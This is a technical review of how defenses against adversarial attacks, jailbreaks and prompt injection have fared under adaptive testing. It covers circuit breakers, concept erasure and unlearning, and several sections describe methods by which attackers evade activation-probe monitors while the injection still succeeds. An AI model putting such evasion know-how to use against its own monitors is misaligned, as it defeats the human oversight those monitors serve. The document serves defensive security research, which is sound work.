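| ASIDE | Rotates the embeddings of data tokens | No | Yes | Weights; labels for data tokens |
| AIR | Adds a privilege vector to every token at every layer | No | Yes | Weights; a privilege label for every token |

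## The record of broken defenses in adversarial machine learning

Defenses tested only against static attacks have a poor record. The longest part of that record concerns image classifiers, which are attacked with *adversarial examples*, pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives the wrong label. Four studies published between 2017 and 2025, the last of them on language models, re-tested 44 defenses with stronger attacks and at least partly broke 42 of them.

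### Detectors that read hidden layers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Several read the classifier's hidden layers, much like today's activation probes. Carlini and Wagner tried up to three attackers on each detector: one who didn't know it existed, one who knew its training procedure but not its parameters, and one who knew everything about it.

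The fully informed attacker evaded all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were much weaker than their developers had reported, even against an attacker who did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had.

One detector was a second neural network attached to the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99 percent of weak attacks. When an attacker unaware of the detector used the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent of attacks and also flagged 28 percent of clean images. The informed attacker evaded it completely. This required altering the image 34 percent more than fooling the classifier alone, but the change was still invisible. Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped. On images of handwritten digits, an attacker who trained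 a similar detector on separate data produced images that fooled the real one 84 percent of the time, or 98 percent with somewhat more alteration.

Another detector applied linear classifiers to hidden layers, much as a linear probe does. Its developers had reported that the first of these classifiers caught 80 percent of attacks with no false alarms. On small color photographs, Carlini and Wagner found that it caught 56 percent, with a false alarm rate of 40 percent. A third detector checked whether an image's activations in the last hidden layer were typical of its class. On the same photographs, the altered image looked more typical than the original 80 percent of the time.

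The detector that did best ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It caught 60 percent of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They worked out why, changed what the attack optimized, and then succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. The successful attack still needed about five times as much alteration on color photographs, and this detector was the only one of the ten they did not call completely broken.

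One of the ten resembles an always-on defense because it blurred every image before classifying it. The blur removed most of the weaker adversarial examples, but an attacker who took it into account needed no extra alteration to the images.

Combining weak defenses also added little protection beyond that of the individual defenses, according to the attacks reported in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017).

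### Hidden gradients and inadequate self-tests

Some image defenses add a step, such as rounding pixel values or randomly transforming the image, that makes gradients useless to an attacker. Gradient attacks then fail, but adversarial images still exist.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attackers. Seven depended on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and one partly, using techniques such as approximating or averaging the missing gradients.

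One of the seven defenses re-encoded each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had kept 80 percent accuracy under its developers' white-box attack. The new attack cut that to 30 percent, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The original paper already contained a sign that its white-box attack was weak. A black-box attack, using adversarial images made for a different model, had reduced accuracy further, to 67 percent. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack does better only if the white-box attack is flawed.

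By 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive test by its own developers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques. The original adaptive tests had mostly applied suitable techniques poorly, for example by optimizing a quantity that did not match the attacker's goal.

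The most instructive case is a defense built from a set of detectors. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected it to resist their attack. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the attack cut robust accuracy from 30 to 11 percent for one version and from 55 to 37 percent for the other. The defense lost much of its advantage but kept some value. Another defense they attacked in the same study fell to 0 percent accuracy and did not detect a single attack.

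### What survived

The two defenses that held up in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and teaches it the correct labels for the images that fooled it. Because the developer generates new attacks as the model changes, the model can't memorize a fixed list of them.

The better of the two, the best empirical defense of its day, kept 47 percent accuracy on small color photographs when the attacker could change each color value by about 3 percent of its range. An ordinary classifier gets about 95 percent of these photographs right when nobody attacks it, and close to none under such an attack. Athalye and colleagues add that the defense is hard to scale to large image collections and gives limited protection against kinds of alteration it was not trained on.

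Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no alteration below a stated size can change the answer. Athalye and colleagues left two such defenses out of their study. A stronger attack cannot overturn a valid proof, but the proof covers only alterations of the stated kind and size. That is a serious limitation for prompt injection, because the attacker can write an entire email.

Adversarial training has not carried over easily to language models. Nasr and colleagues argue that it gives meaningful robustness only when new attacks are optimized inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Several language-model defenses instead train on attacks prepared in advance. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced circuit breakers, argues that earlier methods borrowed from image classification usually reduce a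 model's capability in proportion to the robustness they add.

### Twelve language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. They used four families of attack: gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores to write better attacks), automated search that revises promising attacks, and a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defense, they tried only the families they thought most likely to work.

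| Defense | What it does | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Retrain activations on harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Every case tested |
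| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Classifies text | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text (proprietary) | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed every time; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

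Static attacks had succeeded far less often than adaptive ones, as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The benchmarks and attacks differ from row to row in the table, so its figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

Human attackers did better than the automated search. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. But hundreds of people took part, and a scenario counted as a human success if any one of them succeeded.

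Only one of the twelve defenses, circuit breakers, works on the model's representations, and it defends against jailbreaks. None of them steers activations or reads them to detect injections. The study is strong evidence about how language-model defenses have been tested, but much less direct evidence about the defenses in the previous section.

### Circuit breakers, tested again and again

Circuit breakers have had more independent scrutiny than most representation-level defenses. In the original tests, they cut the average success rate of a range of unfamiliar single-turn jailbreaks to 3.8 percent. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reach a 100 percent success rate against them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Their attacker saw the defended model's outputs and a score.

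*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) showed, within about a month of the defense's release, that it was much less robust to embedding-space attacks than first reported. In these attacks, the attacker directly sets the vectors that enter the model instead of choosing words. The original evaluation had reported success rates of 15.7 and 9.6 percent on two models, which looked suspiciously low because an attacker with unlimited freedom over the input should nearly always succeed. Better optimization and a better starting point raised the rates to 57.2 and 51.7 percent. Checking several generated responses per request, instead of one, raised both to 100 percent.

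The last step changes the measurement as well as the attack, because more responses give the attack more chances to succeed. Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100 percent on three models without circuit breakers, and they describe this level of access as unrealistic for proprietary models. An attacker who can only send an email cannot set a model's input vectors. Their result mainly shows that the original robustness figures were wrong for this kind of attack.

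Human testers have also broken these defenses using only a chat interface. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt and allowed several turns of conversation. On Cygnet, a closed model from the developers of circuit breakers, the testers succeeded on 70.4 percent of 240 harmful requests. The developers had reported 0 percent for the automated attacks they tried, though in a different set-up. The comparison is more direct for three open defenses, including the public circuit-breaker model, where the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Cygnet had also appeared more robust than the public model against automated attacks, but the human testers broke it more often.

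Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined the model's activations to find out why multi-turn jailbreaks work. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded in 54.2 percent of attempts on the circuit-breaker model, only slightly less often than on the original model. The researchers then trained a probe to distinguish the model's activations on harmful single-turn exchanges from those on benign ones, and it scored 99.9 percent on held-out examples. They also ran the probe on harmful answers from five successful multi-turn attacks, which they had carried out and checked by hand. As they gave the model more of the preceding conversation, the probe labeled fewer of the answers' tokens as harmful. With the whole conversation included, it classified the answers as mostly benign.

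Five conversations are a small sample, but nobody had designed these attacks to fool that probe, and its near-perfect score did not predict that it would miss them. The number of turns may matter little, since putting the whole conversation into a single prompt had almost the same effect. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the conversation's content matters more than its structure.

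Circuit breakers have resisted attack in at least one case. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes models that showed an ability only when given a password. Applying the same edit to the activations for every input recovered 99 percent of that ability from an ordinary version, and none from a version with circuit breaking. However, the paper notes that attacks fitted to each input do break circuit breakers.

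*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, the original circuit-breaker paper, also tested probes for detecting harmful content. It acknowledges that it tested them only against attackers who did not know about the probes.

### How the tests went wrong

The same few mistakes recur in both fields. The most common is testing against a fixed list of old attacks, which explains why the attack success rate against Spotlighting jumped from 1 percent to above 95 percent. The problem is worse when the developers also trained the defense on similar attacks, because a low attack success rate may then mean only that the defense has learned the attacks on the list.

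An attack that uses an optimizer is still a weak test if nobody adapts it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues criticize language-model researchers for often applying generic attacks from earlier work unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same habit in 2020, when developers reused adaptive attacks designed for other defenses. Even AutoAttack, then the best automated test for image classifiers, only partly succeeded on two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely with attacks designed by hand. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that there is no equivalent standard test for jailbreaks and that attacks designed by hand for a particular defense are rare.

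Tests with small attack budgets also miss weaknesses. One 2018 image defense resized and padded each picture at random, and its developers dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible." Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that accounted for the randomness and reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. Budgets also distort comparisons between attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the budgets of two jailbreak methods reversed their ranking.

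Developers have often been the only people to test their own defenses. They know the defense best, which should make them good attackers, but they have little reason to keep trying after an attack fails. Outsiders could not always get the code they needed to check the results. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested for this reason. Access had improved by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues obtained code for all thirteen defenses they studied.

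Attack papers err in the other direction, by overstating attack success. *All you need to break LLMs* found in a human evaluation that automated judges overstated jailbreak success by up to 213 percent. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that reported success can also drop sharply when a prompt must work repeatedly instead of once.

### How far the record carries over

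The count of 42 broken defenses out of 44 somewhat overstates how often defenses fail, because a broken defense makes a better paper than one that survives. This bias is probably smaller in the image studies than in the literature at large. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven detection papers to appear, Athalye and colleagues covered a whole class of defenses at one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues say they reported every defense they had initially selected. The follow-ups on circuit breakers had no similar safeguard against this bias, and a researcher who spent a month failing to break circuit breakers might well have published nothing.

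The four studies are not fully independent, because Nicholas Carlini is an author of all of them. But the developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study acknowledged that the attacks on their work were effective, and the thirteenth group did not reply.

"Broken" also covers a wide range, from a detector that catches nothing to one that makes the attacker work five times harder. The record is strong evidence that a new defense's reported robustness will shrink when a capable outsider attacks it, but weaker evidence that the defense will be useless, particularly against attackers who make little effort or know nothing about it. *All you need to break LLMs* calls the amount of computation behind Nasr and colleagues' attacks unrealistic, and many real attackers would use less.

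Text defenses are harder to break automatically than image defenses. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so a gradient attack can approach a solution in small steps, whereas replacing one word with another is a jump that can change a model's behavior unpredictably. But text attackers have more freedom in what they can change. An image attacker has to keep the picture looking the same, while someone planting an instruction in a web page can rephrase it in any way that still works on the model.

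A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a text defense than for an image defense. A probe or steering method that has survived only gradient attacks still needs testing against automated search and human attackers.

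## What the mathematics of concept erasure guarantees

Like certified defenses for images, concept erasure comes with a proof. It guarantees that no linear probe can learn the erased concept from the edited versions of the activations used to fit the eraser. Researchers developed the method mainly for fairness, for example to stop a classifier from using a person's gender. A defender could use it to erase the concept "this is an instruction" from the activations for untrusted text, hoping that the model would treat a planted request like any other sentence.

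Concept erasure is harder to apply to prompt injection than to fairness, its original use. The fairness work aims to prevent a classifier from detecting gender in texts that nobody wrote to help it. An injection defense has to prevent the rest of the model from using the erased concept, even when an attacker chooses the text.

### From many projections to one

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects out the direction the classifier uses, so that classifier can no longer predict the concept. A new classifier can often still predict it from another direction, so INLP repeats both steps on the projected data.

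Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP by trying to erase whether a word leaned male or female from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. Removing the first ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4 percent, whereas removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as "he" and "she" lowered it only to 80.7 percent. A neural network with a single hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy after all 35 rounds, as they expected, since INLP only aims to stop linear classifiers.

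INLP can need many rounds because the direction a classifier uses may differ from the direction between the class averages. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for injected text and (0, 0) for clean text, and the two numbers are correlated so that the best classifier uses only the first. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the next classifier can use the second number. Projecting out (2, 1), the difference between the averages, moves both to (0, 0) in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a single projection of this kind and found that it protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing other information less.

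### The LEACE theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal averages are exactly what linear erasure requires. Let X be the activation and Z its class, A or B. If

E[X | Z = A] = E[X | Z = B]

then no linear predictor b + w · X has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. The converse also holds: if the averages differ, some linear predictor beats every constant one on log loss, the loss normally used to train a logistic probe.

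A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two penalties. Log loss and squared error are both convex. The proof takes one line:

E[L(b + w · X, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + w · E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + w · E[X], Z)]

The inequality holds because replacing every activation with its class average cannot increase the expected value of a convex loss. The equality holds because the class averages are the same. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives the same answer for every input.

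Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that does so while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For two classes, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the class averages, and w is the direction used by the best least-squares classifier. In the example above, δ = (2, 1), w = (1, 0) and, if the classes are equally common, μ = (1, 0.5). LEACE moves both class averages to (1, 0.5). It leaves an activation at (1, 3) where it is, because the first number is already average. An ordinary projection along δ, centered on the same point, would move it to (0, 2.5).

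The difference matters more in a real model. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, a small language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 but still left some linear information about them. When LEACE erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

### Equal averages can hide different activations

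Suppose that, after erasure, class A sits at −1 and +1 and class B at −3 and +3, with all four points equally likely. Both classes average 0, so the theorem applies. A predictor that always answers "50 percent" has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A logistic predictor that gives B a probability of σ(x) has a loss of about 1.18, mostly because it gives B a probability of only about 5 percent at −3. The best weight is 0, so no logistic predictor does better than always answering "50 percent."

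But |x| is 1 for every A and 3 for every B, so it separates the classes perfectly. A neural network can easily compute |x|, because it equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and many networks are built from units that compute max(0, x). The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the theorem does not prevent them from recovering the erased concept.

Even a linear rule can beat guessing on accuracy here. Labeling everything above 2 as B is right for three of the four points. The theorem allows this because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can also have an AUROC other than 0.5 when the averages are equal. A logistic probe trained to its optimum on the erased data will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data, but LEACE guarantees this by construction, so it is not evidence about new inputs.

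Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can erase a concept so thoroughly that no nonlinear classifier can detect it without also destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure worked against the type of classifier used to fit them but worked poorly against other types.

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed at an earlier layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projected a direction out at all 80 layers of a model. The associated behavior became rarer but still appeared in 9 completions in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other.

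Belrose and colleagues also erase at every layer, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size had no measurable effect. Language models rely heavily on parts of speech, so erasing a narrower concept might raise the loss less. Nobody knows whether "this is an instruction" is narrow enough, since a model needs to understand instructions even to summarize an email that contains them.

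### New inputs and hidden groups

LEACE makes the class averages equal on the data used to fit it. A small difference remains on new data of the same kind. He et al. show that, for a strong signal, the square of this difference grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples, so four times as many examples would roughly halve the difference.

More data does not protect against an attacker who picks unusual inputs. In the example with four points, let B be injected text. Its average is 0 only because −3 and +3 are equally common. An attacker who keeps only the wordings that land at +3 raises the average to 3, and the theorem no longer applies.

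Equal overall averages can also hide differences within groups. Suppose injected text has the value +1 in emails and −1 on web pages, while clean text has the value −1 in emails and +1 on web pages. With equal numbers of each, both overall averages are 0, but anyone who knows whether a text is an email or a web page can separate the classes perfectly. A language model usually has information about what kind of document it is processing.

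He and colleagues found this kind of leak in chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube from the X-rays' embeddings, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Tubes were strongly associated with the diagnosis, a collapsed lung, which appeared in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube. He and colleagues proved that with any such association, embeddings that keep a linear signal of the diagnosis cannot be free of linear information about the tube both overall and within each diagnosis at the same time. A defender would face the same conflict if injected instructions were more common in some kinds of document and the model needed to distinguish between those kinds.

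### More than one direction can control a behavior

The theorem concerns what can be predicted from a model's activations, but a defense has to change the model's behavior. If following injected instructions never depended on the erased direction, removing that direction will not stop the attack.

Refusal of harmful requests is an example of how this could happen. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Every direction inside such a cone affects refusal, whereas earlier work had suggested that a single direction determines whether a model refuses.

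Removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for independent directions, meaning that removing one left the others' presence in the activations almost unchanged, and still found several. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing more of these directions together defeated refusal more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard single direction. Changing the prompt's wording could also suppress one of the independent directions, and the changed prompts got past refusal 36 percent of the time.

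Obeying an injection may not have the same structure as refusing a harmful request. ARGUS reports several directions, which hint that the structure is the same, but Russinovich showed that a direction can track an attack without controlling the response.

### Erasure in image generators

The most extensive adversarial tests of erasure come from work on text-to-image models. In that field, "concept erasure" means suppressing a model's ability to produce a particular object, style or person (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*). Some methods retrain the model and others project out directions, but few have anything like LEACE's guarantee.

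In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) attacked all seven concept-erasure methods they knew of for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The attacker had the edited model's weights, knew the erasure method and had example images of the concept, but could not change the weights. All seven methods failed. The original model produced recognizable images of ten test objects 77.9 percent of the time on average. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates its edit in closed form as LEACE does, reduced this to 2.9 percent, and the attack raised it to 59.4 percent. Across the seven methods, the rate under attack ranged from 40.3 to 79.5 percent.

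One method kept three of the ten objects at or below 0.2 percent even under attack, while others came back almost completely. Most of what the attack recovered was probably still in the model rather than learned anew from the example images, because the attack worked much less well for concepts that were missing from a model's training data.

Later methods have done much better. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) compared nine methods, including their own, PARSE, in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*. The table shows the share of attempts in which the erased concept appeared, first with an ordinary request and then under Pham and colleagues' white-box attack.

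| Method | Van Gogh style: ordinary request | Van Gogh style: attack | Garbage truck: ordinary request | Garbage truck: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 76.0% | 65.5% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| UCE | 65.0% | 76.6% | 0% | 92.1% |
| AdaVD | 5.0% | 74.8% | 0% | 95.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 54.9% | 0% | 91.3% |
| STEREO | 0% | 16.9% | 0% | 9.8% |
| PARSE | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 8.6% |

AdaVD is the closest to the simple projections described above, since it projects the target's directions out of the values in the model's attention layers. It stopped every ordinary request for a garbage truck but almost no attacks. STEREO and PARSE search for inputs that bring the concept back and then erase those as well, much as adversarial training does. AdvUnlearn also trains against adversarial prompts but failed on the garbage truck, so including attacks in the erasure process is not enough by itself.

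Choosing the right things to erase seems to matter more. With only its basic projection, PARSE let 95 percent of attacks on the garbage truck concept succeed. Searching the model's vocabulary for related concepts to erase cut this to 13 percent, and adding the search for new attacks cut it to 8.6 percent. Saha and colleagues tested their own method, and its internal search resembles the attack in the table, so these figures probably overstate its robustness to other attacks. *VisualErase* (2026) also describes attacks on image erasure that work directly on the image as the model generates it, rather than through text.

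Making erasure robust can also damage concepts that should remain. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to about 52 percent with STEREO, compared with 81.1 percent for its own method. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, explain such damage mathematically for edits like UCE. If a concept worth keeping overlaps with the target by a factor λ, in a suitably scaled space, the edit changes it at least λ times as much as it changes the target. Harmless instructions, such as the steps of a recipe, presumably overlap heavily with injected ones.

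### Unlearning that only hides knowledge

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested RMU, a leading method that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. RMU cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

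Reading answers directly from the model's intermediate layers yielded at most 31.8 percent accuracy, which suggested that the knowledge was almost gone. But an attacker who could alter activations while the model ran recovered 64.7 percent accuracy, slightly above the original model's, without changing any weights. An attack that changed only the prompt reached 53.9 percent, though finding it required white-box access. The knowledge was still in the weights, even though reading the intermediate layers had not revealed it.

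Other methods were harder to reverse. The same kind of activation attack reached 45.1 percent on a model unlearned with NPO and 50.7 percent on one with ordinary safety training.

### No adaptive test of erasure against prompt injection

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published prompt-injection defense that erases a concept from activations and has been tested against an adaptive attacker. CounterSteer is the closest, but before the final rescaling, it shifts the activations of injected and clean text by the same constant amount. The distance between their averages therefore stays the same, and LEACE's theorem does not apply. ASIDE rotates embeddings, which preserves all the information in them.

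Two other defenses sound similar to concept erasure, but neither removes a concept from the model's activations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses instruction-sensitive projections only to detect injections. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) trains a model to respond as it would if the injected part of the input were missing. The erasing happens in the training inputs, and the paper acknowledges that it did not evaluate adaptive attacks.

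We cannot infer a success rate for attacks on such a defense from the results in image generation and unlearning. Many of the attackers in those studies could do things that the sender of an email cannot, such as set input vectors directly or change activations. An injection defense may also have an easier goal than an image eraser, which has to make a concept unreachable. The injection defense can leave the content of a request intact as long as the model doesn't act on it. But the model still has to understand the text, so the defender cannot just destroy the information.

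These results show that erasure may not have worked even if a probe can't detect the concept or the model blocks ordinary requests for it. AdaVD blocked every plain request for a garbage truck but failed against 95.5 percent of attacks. A convincing test of an injection eraser would have to let an attacker search for new wordings that defeat the edited model, and measure how often the model follows the injected instructions.

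## Tests in which the attacker has the weights and the defense

In white-box tests of probes, gated steering, always-on steering and AIR, the probes did worst. Always-on steering and AIR held up better, though some of the attacks on them were too weak to provide much evidence of robustness.

### Evading a probe and still hijacking the model

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Jahed and Alouani, 2026), attacks evaded all five TaskTracker probes at once on 93.91 percent of poisoned inputs for Phi-3 and 99.63 percent for Llama-3 8B. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), attacks cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100 percent to 0 while 90 percent of the jailbreaks still worked.

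The jailbreak attacks both elicited harmful answers from the model and evaded the probes. The TaskTracker figures measure only evasion, because an input counted as a success if the probes classified it as clean, regardless of what the model then wrote.

Jahed and Alouani also checked what the models wrote, but they call this check preliminary and give no counts. Llama-3 behaved much as it had before the attack was optimized. It answered all the users' harmless questions and carried out some of the injected instructions, so an injection can evade these probes and still work. Phi-3, however, usually dropped the user's task and rambled about words from the attacker's added text.

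They argue that this still serves the attacker, because the user does not get an answer. That is true if the attacker only wants to disrupt the assistant. But an attacker who wants the assistant to forward a private message fails if the model just rambles about stray words. The 93.91 percent for Phi-3 therefore probably overstates how often a targeted attack would succeed. The rate for Llama-3 would also be lower than 99.63 percent, since the model ignored some injections even without any attempt at evasion.

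### When evasion makes the model worse at its task

Evading a monitor can make the model's output less useful to the attacker, and Phi-3's rambling is an extreme case. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* found a milder one when a model had to write SQL, the language of database queries. Some of the monitors were ordinary probes. Others used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. A monitor can then watch the features associated with SQL. The attacks could evade these monitors, but doing so could make the model worse at writing correct SQL.

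A likely reason is that SQL has to be exactly right. A query with one wrong column name fails, whereas a judge may count a jailbreak as successful even if the harmful answer is vague or clumsy. An attacker who has to disturb the model's activations to get past a monitor can disturb them more and still succeed when the output doesn't have to be exact.

Injections that call a tool are closer to SQL in this respect. In the email competition, for example, the assistant had to send the right content to the right address. But copying an address is much easier than composing a query, and a model may manage it even in a disturbed state. None of the white-box tests described here measured this loss of performance in tool-using agents, so defenders can't yet rely on it.

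The same paper reports that its attacks failed to find activations that were almost at right angles to the natural ones and still produced the original behavior. This limit on how far activations can be disguised offers little protection to a single linear probe, because an attacker can evade the probe with a much smaller change. Suppose the natural activation is (3, 4) and the probe raises an alarm when the first number exceeds 2. Changing the activation to (1, 4) avoids the alarm, and its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

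### Retraining the probes

A defender can collect the inputs that got past the probes and train new probes on them. Jahed and Alouani did this for Phi-3. They generated a number of attacks on the original probes, set some aside for testing, and added the rest to the training data. The original probes had caught almost none of the ten held-out attacks. The retrained ones did far better:

| Phi-3 inputs | Original probes | Retrained probes |
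|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, all five probes correct | 0–0.2% | 79.8–99.4% |
| Held-out attacks, majority correct | 0.1–1.6% | 98.8–100% |
| Ordinary injections, majority correct | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Clean text, majority correct | 94.3% | 85.3% |

Retraining also increased false alarms, as the last row shows. In a mailbox that receives 200 clean messages a day, the original probes would raise about 11 false alarms and the retrained ones about 30. One cause is the probe at the earliest layer, which flagged 99.8 percent of clean text after retraining. Since that probe almost always votes "attack", a majority usually needs only two of the other four votes, which makes the probes more likely to flag both attacks and clean text. Leaving the earliest probe out and setting a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

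Jahed and Alouani also tried a method from image classification that needs less compute because it alters the stored activations directly instead of running the model on new text. The resulting probes, combined by majority vote, flagged 82 percent of clean text as poisoned and still missed many of the held-out attacks. The researchers suspect that the altered activations differed too much from any that real text produces. If so, a probe trained on them may learn to resist activations that no attacker could cause and remain vulnerable to real attacks.

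Jahed and Alouani had designed the held-out attacks to beat the old probes, so testing the retrained probes on them was a static test. An adaptive attacker would design new attacks against the retrained probes. Jahed and Alouani tried this too and describe the retrained probes as "extremely resistant", with successful attacks very difficult to find from several starting points. This result matters most to a defender, but it is the least documented in the paper. They give no success rate and do not say how long they searched.

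In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, 70 rounds of retraining did not secure the monitor against further attack. The paper's hypothesis is that models can represent a concept, and act on it, using many different activations. If that is right, each round of retraining trains the probe on the activations that the last attack used and leaves others available for the next one.

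The two results may be compatible. One concerns injections and the other harmful requests, and a single round of retraining may have been enough to defeat one search method but not a better one. Still, the failure deserves more weight because it is documented and came after 70 rounds, while the success came after only one and is undocumented. The paper also explores training the *model* so that its activations are easier to monitor, but presents this only as a first step.

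Some weaknesses come from how a detector combines its scores, and a defender can fix those without new training data. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) attacked a jailbreak detector on Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention heads. The detector went from catching every harmful test prompt to catching none, and jailbreak success rose from 6.7 to 95 percent.

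Their detector had averaged its score over all the tokens in the prompt, so low scores elsewhere could outweigh the harmful request. They replaced the average with a weighted one:

s = Σ aₜsₜ

where sₜ is the score of token t and the weight aₜ grows exponentially with that score. Suppose three tokens score 8, −4 and −4. Their plain average is 0. If each weight is proportional to the exponential of the score, the first token gets nearly all the weight and the result is about 8. With its threshold set to flag 1 percent of benign prompts, the new detector caught every one of the evading prompts, and a fresh attack aimed at it also failed.

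In these tests the attacker could only add text to a fixed harmful request. Bosco and Srinivasan note that the tests don't cover an attacker who rewrites the request itself, which anyone writing an injection is free to do. The repair blocks one way to evade the detector, but the results don't show that the detector would recognize an injection in unfamiliar wording.

### Steering behind a gate

An attacker who evades a detector also avoids any edit that depends on it. ICON, ARGUS and AGRI, the gated injection defenses, report no tests on agents in which the attacker adapted to the defense, according to Russinovich. The closest white-box evidence comes from jailbreaks.

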